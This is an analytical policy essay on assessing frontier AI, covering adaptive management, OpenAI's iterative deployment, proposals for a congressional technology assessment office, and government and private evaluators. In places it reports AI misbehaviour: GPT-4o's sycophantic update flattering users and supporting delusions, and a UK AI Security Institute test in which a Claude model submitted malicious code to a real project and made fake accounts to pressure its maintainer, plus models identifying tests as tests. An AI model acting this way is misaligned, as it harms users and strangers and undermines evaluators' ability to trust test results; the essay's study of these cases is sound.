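David Collingridge's dilemma is that an early review lacks information about a technology's effects, but by the time those effects are clear, people have built jobs and habits around the technology and changing it is expensive. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) describes two ways to respond. Assessors can try harder to anticipate the effects while the design is still easy to change, or society can introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it.

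### Social scientists in the laboratory

Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, proposed that social scientists work alongside engineers from the start of a research programme. They thought the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had been too far from the laboratories, because it usually waited for a politician's request and then advised on responding to what engineers had already made. They did not expect to predict a technology's effects. Nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance either, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage.

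Their method has four parts, which run at the same time. They illustrated it with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms:

- **Historical comparison.** Before anyone makes artificial cells that deliver drugs, assessors study how people responded to organ transplants, or to genetically modified organisms in medicine and in farming.
- **Mapping the research.** Assessors use publications and interviews to find out which laboratories are doing what. A 1995 survey of nanotechnology publications had found many kinds of researchers but little exchange between them.
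- **Early warning.** Surveys and studies of news coverage show what worries people before a product exists. Chemists had suggested releasing tiny porous crystals into polluted air to trap the pollutants. People would breathe the crystals in, and a survey could bring out that concern while the chemists could still change the design.
- **Assessment and choice.** Assessors and a laboratory write a scenario of where the research might lead. Members of the public discuss it with the scientists, and together they develop alternatives. The scientists take these back to their colleagues and may choose different research questions.

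Afterwards, the assessors check whether the research followed the original scenario or one of the alternatives. This makes the method testable in principle, although a laboratory might change course for reasons unrelated to the assessment. Guston and Sarewitz foresaw practical difficulties because nanotechnology was already too large for a single assessment and the public rarely takes an interest in a technology until it is on sale.

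Guston later directed a centre at Arizona State University that put these methods into practice under the name "anticipatory governance". *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2013) defines this as a broad capacity across society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines foresight, public engagement and integration, which brings social and natural scientists together. Foresight means imagining several plausible futures without betting on one, which should help people respond more quickly to whichever one arrives.

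The best evidence from nanotechnology concerns integrating social research into laboratories. In a 33-month study inside a laboratory, Fisher found preliminary signs that researchers could become more alert to the social implications of their work without compromising it. The STIR project then tested whether a quicker version would work elsewhere, sending ten doctoral students from nine universities in six countries to study a pair of laboratories each. The Arizona centre, CNS-ASU, reported that contact with social scientists led nanotechnology researchers to make "productive, reflexive decisions". All these findings come from people who ran the programmes. They concern how scientists think and decide, and do not show that any product did less harm.

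### Trying the same methods on AI

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared language models with earlier technologies in *What's in the Chatterbox?* (2022), published seven months before ChatGPT. They warned that data centres would burden nearby communities, and that the models would change skilled work and deepen social divisions. They covered data centres better than OpenAI's early documents, which never estimated the total demand for electricity. But they worked outside the companies and so had no part in designing the models.

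Deng and colleagues came closer to integration. They interviewed 25 computing researchers at technology companies about the possible harms of their work, and found misconceptions about social impact, a culture that favoured speed, and too little practical support. How closely researchers worked with product teams also affected whether they considered harm. They then designed an assessment template with these researchers and 16 specialists, and had 15 research interns at a large American technology company try it for a week. The trial was long enough to test whether the template was usable, but too short to show whether it would change a research project, and interns have little power to stop one.

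Social scientists face a bigger obstacle in getting access to AI developers than they did with nanotechnology laboratories. The US government planned to spend more than $400 million on nanotechnology in 2001, so it could encourage the laboratories it funded to admit social scientists. Frontier AI developers rely mostly on private money and can refuse. A law that placed government evaluators inside these companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, could also send someone to study how people are likely to use a model, but that person would need enough influence to change the model's design.

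### Adaptive management

In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), the ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues described a way to act without a reliable forecast. Managers write down what they expect from a decision, choose what to measure, and plan what they will change if the results differ. They then act, measure, adjust and repeat.

In 1996, managers of the Colorado River released a week-long artificial flood from Glen Canyon Dam to rebuild sandbars downstream. Scientists had expected the water to lift sand from the riverbed, but measurements showed that much of it came from existing sandbars. An impact statement containing the original forecast would have been wrong, but because managers monitored the flood's effects, they learned to time later floods to follow storms that had washed fresh sand into the river.

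In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, Karkkainen (2002) proposed building environmental review around such monitoring. He blamed many of NEPA's faults on its dependence on predictions made before a project starts. Because anyone can dispute a prediction, agencies pad their statements for fear of lawsuits, or avoid writing a full one by promising measures to keep harm below the level that requires one. Karkkainen saw some good in these promises, since the cost of a full statement gives agencies a reason to reduce harm. But NEPA does not require agencies to check afterwards whether the measures worked.

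Suppose an agency plans a road that would kill enough deer to require a full impact statement. It promises fences, predicts that few deer will die, and writes a shorter document instead. Under NEPA, the agency can build the road and never count the dead deer. Karkkainen would require the agency to count them and to improve the fences if too many died. The Council on Environmental Quality also acknowledged the need for follow-up in a study of NEPA's effectiveness, where it called monitoring and adaptive management "The Challenge for the Future".

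AI developers make similar promises to adjust later when they release a capable model in the belief that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. That belief is a forecast they can check by measuring how often users get past the safeguards. But a vague promise can become an excuse for careless work now. A developer's plan should therefore state which results would lead to which changes, and someone outside the company should be able to enforce it.

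### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company releases its models in stages and learns from their use. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early models such as GPT-2 with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, in which experience with one model helps make the next one safe. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, which it had also released in stages.

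Iterative deployment resembles adaptive management, but the company controls every step. OpenAI decides what to measure, what result would justify withdrawing a model, and how much to tell the public. Its Preparedness Framework guides these choices in advance for the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons, but in spring 2025 OpenAI had no comparable rule for a model's personality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

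OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how a released update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably encouraged sycophancy. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

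A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it despite some testers' unease. Events then moved quickly:

- **Thursday, April 24.** OpenAI began the release, which it completed the next day.
- **Sunday, April 27.** After two days of monitoring, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
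- **Monday, April 28.** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions.

OpenAI could act within days because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. But even a few days can affect many people when a product has 500 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the rate OpenAI estimated later that year, about 350,000 of those users would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in any week. Nobody knows how many of these 350,000 people used the flattering version or were harmed by it.

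The user trial failed because people liked being flattered, so OpenAI's measure of success improved as the flattery got worse. Testing the update on ten times as many users would not have fixed this, and would probably have made OpenAI more confident in it. Monitoring needs at least one measure that does not depend on whether users are pleased, such as how often the model agrees with a plainly false belief.

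OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it had put too little information in its release notes.

### Documents that change with the system

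Better records might have exposed the problem earlier. Mehta and colleagues argue for "dynamic documentation", which developers revise for as long as a system is in use. They contrast it with model cards, which describe a single model's performance at one moment. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 combined several models with safety filters, some of which depended on user feedback. A separate card for each part would not have explained how the whole system behaved, and any card would soon have been outdated.

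Mehta and colleagues prefer a format called a Reward Report, in which designers write down what they want the system to achieve, how they will measure success and how it might fail, then log every later change. For the GPT-4o update, the designers would have had to explain how a reward for pleasing users could go wrong. Flattery is an obvious answer, and writing it down might have led someone to test for it.

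Reward Reports do not track performance over time by themselves, so Mehta and colleagues suggest sorting users' complaints by standard measures and regularly adding the results to the reports. The public could then compare one version with the next. However, a company could rewrite its old expectations to match what happened, so a regulator should keep dated copies. Someone also has to act on the record, for example by withdrawing a model if its results get worse.

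### When a developer can safely learn from a release

Van de Poel lists 16 conditions for introducing an experimental technology responsibly. Four of the practical ones matter most here: people can see any harm, the harm stays limited, the harm is reversible, and someone is able and willing to withdraw the model.

A small trial can limit the harm without losing much information. Suppose a new model seriously harms one user in 10,000. The chance of finding at least one case among n users is:

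P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a model harms one in every 10,000 users, releasing it to about 30,000 people gives a 95 percent chance of at least one case, and about three people would be harmed. Releasing it immediately to 500 million people would harm about 50,000, and the developer would learn little more about whether the problem exists. The calculation assumes that the developer recognises a case when it happens, which OpenAI failed to do in its user trial.

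Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, express this trade-off more generally. They would choose the test with the highest value of:

expected information gained − expected harm − expected cost

The total harm is a weighted sum of different kinds of harm, such as unfairness and loss of privacy. Expected harm rises in proportion to the number of users in a trial, while each additional user adds less information than the last. This favours starting with a small trial for most risks, but not for biological weapons, because a single user could cause an epidemic and even a small trial could therefore harm many people.

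Published weights fail the test because nobody can withdraw them. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and others can retrain it to remove its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that anyone considering publication should examine how malicious people might modify a model. A developer could first run the model on its own servers for a few months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. But customers could not freely retrain the model during that period, so the trial would not cover one of the most dangerous uses.

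Theft is worse, because the developer may not know it has happened and the thief has strong reasons to hide what the model is doing. Withdrawing a product does not help much either, because someone can still steal a model that the company considers too dangerous to sell if the weights remain on its servers.

Internal deployment does better on most of the conditions, since the company can watch a small number of users and end their access at once. In 2026 OpenAI paused a model built for very long tasks after monitored internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, then restored access with new tests and stronger safeguards. But outsiders learn of such problems only if the company tells them or the law requires it to report incidents. Switching off a model may also leave damage behind, such as flawed code it wrote for its successor.

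Slow social harms are the hardest to detect. A loss of writing skills among students would not prompt complaints within days, and researchers would struggle to separate the effect of AI from other changes. OpenAI admitted after the sycophancy episode that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Releasing a feature in some regions before others would provide a comparison, and surveys before and after could measure gradual changes, though this would take years.

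By then, withdrawal may be difficult for the reason Collingridge gave. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some because they had grown attached to it, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update easily because hardly anyone had come to depend on it.

### Who bears the risk

The people harmed when a real-world test reveals a problem are rarely the ones who decided to run the test. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, accepts that developers need tests under real conditions because laboratory tests miss much of how people use a model. But people may not know they are part of a test, and those who do know may be unable to opt out if their employer or a government office uses the system. Companies can also keep what they learn private, so the public may bear the risk without learning the results.

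Mollen also doubts that finding a problem will always lead to a better model, since a language model is harder to redesign than a toaster. OpenAI did restore a better version of GPT-4o, but a school or business that rents a model can usually only stop using it. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* adds that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety even though they are the subjects of the experiment.

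Medical researchers normally ask each participant for informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this is unworkable for a technology that affects whole populations, because one person could veto something that benefits millions. He would instead require that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, that the people affected be informed, have some influence over it and be able to leave it, and that vulnerable groups be protected. OpenAI's releases in 2025 fell well short of this. Users could leave and complain, but no public body had approved the releases.

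Defenders of iterative deployment reply that waiting has risks too. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt while the stakes are relatively low. If companies withheld their models for years, society would meet a much more powerful system all at once, with "one shot to get it right". With gradual release, users also benefit from each model in the meantime. This is a good argument for releasing a slightly better writing assistant. The flattery problem, for example, might have been much harder to correct if it had first appeared in a system that managed people's finances and medical care.

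The argument is weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that science does not require anyone to run an experiment that they expect to kill everyone. It also argues that OpenAI should have to show that its plan is safe, and that the public never agreed to the risk. This objection holds even if progress is gradual, because a predictable danger can still be irreversible.

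In 2023, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits, and in 2025 it suggested limiting riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings. An adaptive management plan would specify in advance which test results require such changes and who besides OpenAI could insist on them.

For ordinary harms, OpenAI's proposed trials with volunteers come closer to informed consent. But people who volunteer to try new software are probably more confident with technology than average, and may be less likely to mistake a chatbot's flattery for confirmation of a delusion. Excluding people prone to delusions would protect them during the trial, but the trial could then miss the harm they would suffer after a full release.

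## A technology assessment office for Congress

Members of Congress are writing laws for frontier models, but the companies that build them hold most of the evidence. When Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, it wanted experts who did not work for the executive agencies. Many AI experts now work for companies that the laws would regulate. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes company briefings as a common substitute for independent advice. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, as much as OTA's supporters have been requesting to reopen it.

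### What Congress has now

OTA's closest successor is the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics unit (STAA) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO published its first technology assessment, on biometric checks at the border, in 2002, after Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a trial. GAO created STAA in 2019, and the unit has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100.

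STAA writes full assessments with policy options, two-page summaries called Spotlights, and papers on emerging trends. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments that GAO has finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in the title, including three on generative AI. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) also answers members' questions, mostly by summarising existing research.

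STAA has no secure legal basis. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2020 that Congress had never given GAO statutory authority to assess technology, only instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. The unit is also vulnerable to disputes unrelated to technology. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half. According to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025), Democrats called this retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld funds. GAO's head warned that the cut would force the agency to reduce investment in science and technology.

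Congress held GAO's funding steady that year, but in May 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would cut it by 25 percent, to $611.9 million (Roll Call). An amendment to add money failed 27 to 33. The Senate had not acted by July 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

### Four designs

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the end of July 2026.

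| Design | Main job | Who would control it | Staff | Money | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refounded OTA | In-depth studies with policy options | Board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party | Formerly up to 143 employees | $6 million requested | Funding request in May 2025; revival bill not yet reintroduced in late 2025 |
| Tech FUTURES Act | Continue STAA under its own statute for ten years | Head of GAO, who would consult committees before appointing a director | No number set | $13.4 million a year | Draft seeking sponsors, July 2026 |
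| Tech CONNECT Act | Direct questions to existing experts and fill gaps | Adviser appointed by the leaders of both chambers for five years | No number set | No sum set | Draft seeking sponsors, July 2026 |
| C-TECH | Train House members and staff to use AI | Independent House office | Six at first | $1 million requested | Funding request in March 2026 |

OTA's statute remains in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing its board. Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, requested $6 million for the office in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* (2024). He and 33 other House Democrats repeated the request in May 2025, as Duffany (2025) recounts in *Bring back the OTA*.

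That sum would pay for only a small office. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. At the same cost per employee, $6 million would support about 19 people. Zach Graves of the think tank FAI estimates that a full equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. But OTA also started small, with $2 million in 1974, or $8.6 million in 2019 dollars.

Takano also sponsored a bill to update OTA's duties and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. The bill had 51 House cosponsors in 2019, including one Republican. In the next two Congresses it had 31 and then 11, all Democrats. Thom Tillis, the Republican who had sponsored the Senate version, did not plan to sponsor it again.

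The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, wrote the other two draft bills. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would mainly protect the existing STAA. Under the bill, any member of Congress could request help from STAA, whereas OTA took requests only from committee chairs and its own leadership. A member could also ask STAA to check an assessment that an executive agency had sent to Congress. This would be useful if the Commerce Department's testing centre began reporting to Congress on frontier models.

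However, the draft only authorises $13.4 million a year, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. By Brown's figures, GAO spends about $233,000 a year on the average employee's pay and benefits. At that rate, the authorised sum would cover about 58 people, well below STAA's present staff. Although the draft is meant to secure STAA, the unit could shrink if Congress treated that sum as its whole budget.

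NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create an adviser who mostly refers members to experts at CRS, GAO and elsewhere. The adviser's office would also hold monthly briefings with technology leaders and lend staff to committees. The adviser would have to come from a list of three CRS and three GAO employees. This rules out directly appointing a lobbyist, but also a university scientist or former AI developer who has never joined either agency.

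In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) proposed a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH) on behalf of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff. The office would hold training sessions and office hours on the AI tools that the House has approved. It would not assess models. Staff who used the approved tools every week might ask better questions about them, but would learn little about dangers that appear only in specialised tests.

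Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, recommend two assessment bodies. STAA would concentrate on federal programmes and spending, while a smaller successor to OTA would study emerging technologies and look further ahead. The new office would clearly be responsible for assessing frontier AI, but Congress would have to fund it without taking the money from STAA.

### Keeping up with new models

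OTA's full assessments took 18 months on average. A study that began when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 would be due in February 2027, but GPT-5.2 was already out by December 2025. Bills can move even faster than models, as the FRONTIER Act did when it went from a discussion draft to a formal bill in less than two months.

OTA's slowness matters less if the office studies questions that outlast a single model. A model's score on a virology test may be out of date within months, but an analysis of how many specialists a licensing office needs, or who should pay when a model causes harm, could be useful for years. Members of Congress have debated frontier AI laws since at least 2023, so an office that chose its subjects well could have finished such a study before the latest bills appeared.

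A technology assessment office can also publish work shorter than a full report. OTA gave briefings and wrote shorter memoranda, and STAA published a two-page Spotlight on AI agents in September 2025. Germany's parliamentary technology assessment office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer. An American office could publish a full study once and add a few pages of new test results every three months, so members would not have to wait for a new edition.

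### Access to unreleased models

In its 2025 assessment of generative AI, GAO found it difficult to draw definite conclusions about the risks, partly because private developers do not disclose some key technical information. GAO's rights of access mainly cover federal agencies and organisations that receive federal money. The Tech FUTURES draft would not extend those rights to AI developers.

A refounded OTA would have more power, because its board could, by majority vote, subpoena witnesses and "books, papers, and documents", which should include a developer's internal test reports. If all 12 voting members took part, neither party could issue a subpoena without at least one vote from the other. The board's power to make a company let analysts use an unreleased model is less clear, since a model is not obviously a document.

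OTA could not run its own test facility, but its statute allows it to hire outside organisations and borrow staff from executive agencies. It could pay an independent laboratory to test a model if the developer agreed. If the developer refused, OTA's best option would probably be to go through federal evaluators who already had access to the model.

Executive agencies must give OTA information on request. The Tech CONNECT adviser would have a similar right, except where the law prohibits disclosure. That exception could matter a lot because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. A legal dispute over the exception could last longer than a model stays on the market. Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly requiring the Commerce Department to share its confidential findings with named analysts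 who hold security clearances.

Developers would still worry about leaks. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused an OTA analyst of revealing highly sensitive information in a paper on missile defence. OTA's statute allows the board to withhold trade secrets and other material exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the office could publish its main conclusions and keep the details in a secret annex.

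### Pay and partisan balance

OTA's director and the Tech CONNECT adviser and deputy would each earn the salary for level III of the federal executive pay scale, which was $207,500 in 2025. AI companies can offer far more, including stock. Britain's AI Security Institute has exemptions from normal civil service pay limits, but none of the American designs includes an equivalent. The Tech FUTURES draft would exempt STAA's hiring from civil service laws but would not set higher pay.

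An assessment office needs people who can tell whether a developer's evidence supports its claims, but they don't have to be able to train a frontier model themselves. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks Congress could hire people who know much more than the average legislator, even if they are not at the cutting edge. It could also borrow experts for a particular study, as OTA did. But many AI specialists have worked for a large developer or hope to, so the office would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

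OTA's history also shows how hard it is to appear impartial. Conservatives accused its analysts of trying to discredit President Reagan's missile defence programme. Three outside reviewers supported the disputed 1984 paper, but OTA's director had chosen them, so their approval did little to reassure critics. Graves and Schuman think conservatives' resentment contributed to OTA's closure but mattered less than the new Republican majority's wish for a symbolic budget cut.

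A report on frontier AI could anger either party, for example by finding that a proposed licence would prevent few accidents or that voluntary testing had failed. OTA's evenly divided board would make it harder to dismiss such a report as partisan. The Tech CONNECT design offers less protection, because a majority in either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution.

### What an AI assessment would contain

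GAO's 2025 assessment of generative AI covered electricity and water use and five risks to people. Akin Gump's *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI’s Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) lists these risks as unsafe systems, poor data privacy, cybersecurity, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. The assessment also set out policy options. One drawback GAO identified was the time and money needed for many public and private organisations to reach agreement.

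A committee considering a particular bill would need a narrower study. Suppose a Senate committee wanted to know whether current tests were good enough to support the licensing system in the MONITOR Act. The office could begin by examining tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each test, it would check how often repeated runs gave the same result and whether any model with a low score had later turned out to be dangerous. It could then estimate how many evaluators and computers the government would need.

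The report would compare three options: a licence, a power to block releases, and a duty to publish. For each, it would estimate the delay and describe what would happen if the test result was wrong. It might find that the cyber tests were reliable enough for licensing but the biological ones were not. The committee could use this to rewrite the bill, and the members who set the testing centre's budget could use the staffing estimate. State legislators and courts could also read the public version.

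### Whether Congress would use the advice

Critics have long doubted that members of Congress read such reports. Senator Jim Sasser told OTA in 1979 that colleagues complained its studies mostly ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". Supporters reply that one OTA study, on computer upgrades at the Social Security Administration, saved more than $350 million. But Congress already controlled that agency's budget, and it has no comparable control over private AI developers, so even an excellent assessment might change nothing until members agreed on a law.

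Another objection is that existing agencies already do this work. Representative Ron Packard used this argument to close OTA in 1995, and it is stronger now that STAA exists. In 2025 GAO's chief scientist said the unit could meet "almost any congressional" science and technology need. Kosar disagrees, calling STAA "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. CRS has little spare capacity because, according to Wilson, it has a backlog of thousands of bills to summarise.

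The overlap is a good reason to strengthen STAA before creating a new office, because STAA already has staff and a record of work on AI. Congress could give it a secure budget and access to confidential test results for much less than rebuilding OTA would cost. STAA would still lack a bipartisan board. Schuman, Graves's coauthor, argues that Congress needs an independent assessment body with its own budget line, though he doubted in 2025 that Congress would create one in that political climate.

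Members may also have too little time for the information they already receive. Samuel Hammond of FAI says congressional staff come to him because their bosses want to "do something on AI" but have given them no other direction. A 200-page assessment would not help much at that stage. An analyst on loan to the committee, as the Tech CONNECT draft allows, could explain the choices in an afternoon and return when the committee had a bill to check.

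## Commissions, government institutes and expert panels as assessors

A revived technology assessment office would need money, staff and a board before it could study anything. Commissions, government institutes and private evaluators already assess frontier AI or advise on it. Most have either good access to the models or real independence, but not both.

### What became of the temporary bodies' advice

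Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Members of Congress chose 12 of its 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the others. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These commissioners knew the technology far better than most officials did, but several worked for companies that could profit from the spending they recommended. The commission had no subpoena power. It met in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, sued and a federal judge ruled that it had to open its meetings.

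The final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long and dealt mainly with competition with China. Some of its recommendations were carried out. Congress provided about $39 billion for chip factories in 2022, though it had already authorised such grants before the report. The National Science Foundation opened a trial version of the shared computing service that the commission wanted for researchers. Bills to create a proposed academy to train technologists for government did not pass. The commission closed in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so it could not revise its advice when the technology changed, though Schmidt paid for a private successor.

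The House's bipartisan AI task force had 12 members from each party and no power to compel evidence. It published 89 recommendations in December 2024. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson, who had set up the task force with the Democratic leader, said that much of its work was already obsolete because the leading laboratories were so far ahead, according to his office's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). He also called agreement in Congress "elusive". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) noted that he promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The difficulty of reaching agreement probably explains this better than obsolescence does, since advice on who should be liable for a model's mistakes does not go out of date in 21 months.

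The task force may have mattered more for training its members. Jay Obernolte, its Republican chairman, later drafted the bill that became the FRONTIER Act, and two of its Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, sponsor the SAFE AI Act.

California's working group had the most direct effect on a law. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, and its academics published a draft report in March 2025. Weil, Arnold and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI responded within three weeks. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), they supported computation thresholds as a first filter but warned that any threshold becomes obsolete by default, and said a law should name a competent body to update it. They also objected to a passage that seemed to protect whistleblowers only if a company had broken its own policies, because such a rule would reward companies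 for weak policies.

The final report came out in June, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. The law took up the group's ideas on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers, but not on outside verification, which the group also supported. It lets employees report a serious danger even if the company has broken no policy. It provides less for updating than Weil and colleagues wanted, because only the legislature can change the thresholds.

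The group had no privileged access to any company. It succeeded largely because the governor who would sign the bill had asked for its advice and the bill's sponsor was willing to rewrite the text to follow that advice. The House task force, by contrast, reported to a chamber whose leaders had no bill they wanted to pass.

### A Senate committee on AI

Several senators now want a more powerful panel. In September 2026, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking them to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep pace with AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied by proposing a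 joint committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.

The Senate can give a select committee subpoena power, which none of the temporary bodies above had. A committee could then demand a developer's unpublished test results and question its engineers under oath. It would still need specialists to interpret the answers, and senators could not test a model themselves. Hickenlooper also wrote in his letter that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. Republicans could quote that line whenever the committee published something they disliked, so the bipartisan versions are more likely to produce findings that both parties accept.

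### What the British institute found by testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of a government department. It has no legal power to demand access to models, so developers give it access voluntarily. Ministers can change its remit. When they renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would concentrate on security and not work on bias or freedom of speech.

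One of the institute's tests shows why access is worth having. In July 2026, it was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute's researchers then replayed the scenario. When they told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. An assessor who relied on the model's answers, or on the developer's description of its values, would have recorded that it understood the problem. Only an assessor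 who could run the model many times, varying one detail at a time, could learn that this understanding did not change its behaviour.

The test also has limits. Ordinary customers use models with safeguards on. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output also identified it as a test more often, which may explain the improvement. The institute's setup also let the model reach a real stranger, a hazard that an assessment done on paper does not have.

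### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI, the American counterpart, sits in the Commerce Department and also depends on developers' cooperation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. At GAO's average cost per employee, that budget would cover about 43 people if the centre bought no computing power. Several bills in Congress would nonetheless make CAISSI the main federal tester or regulator of frontier models.

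The centre has also been unstable. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, share the data and set national standards.

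Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Their account is consistent with an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information and described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

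Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be true, since a well-funded centre with access to the president might find more even if it published less. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a result, but outsiders would have difficulty telling because the reports are unpublished.

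### An international panel without access

The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to the old Office of Technology Assessment. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts write it, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. It reviews the published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies.

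No single company or government controls the conclusions of the International AI Safety Report, which makes it useful to a legislator who distrusts both. But the report comes with no power to make developers disclose anything, and it depends on what others have published. Such a review also ages quickly. Writing on the first full edition ended in early December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model, o3. Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. Shorter updates have since been published between editions.

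### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators now have more access than any of these panels. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October 2026 the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

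According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Funding also complicates outside assessment. METR is funded by donations and says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Goodfire is a business whose investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Readers of a harsh report on OpenAI would want to know about that investment, though it does not make Goodfire's work unreliable.

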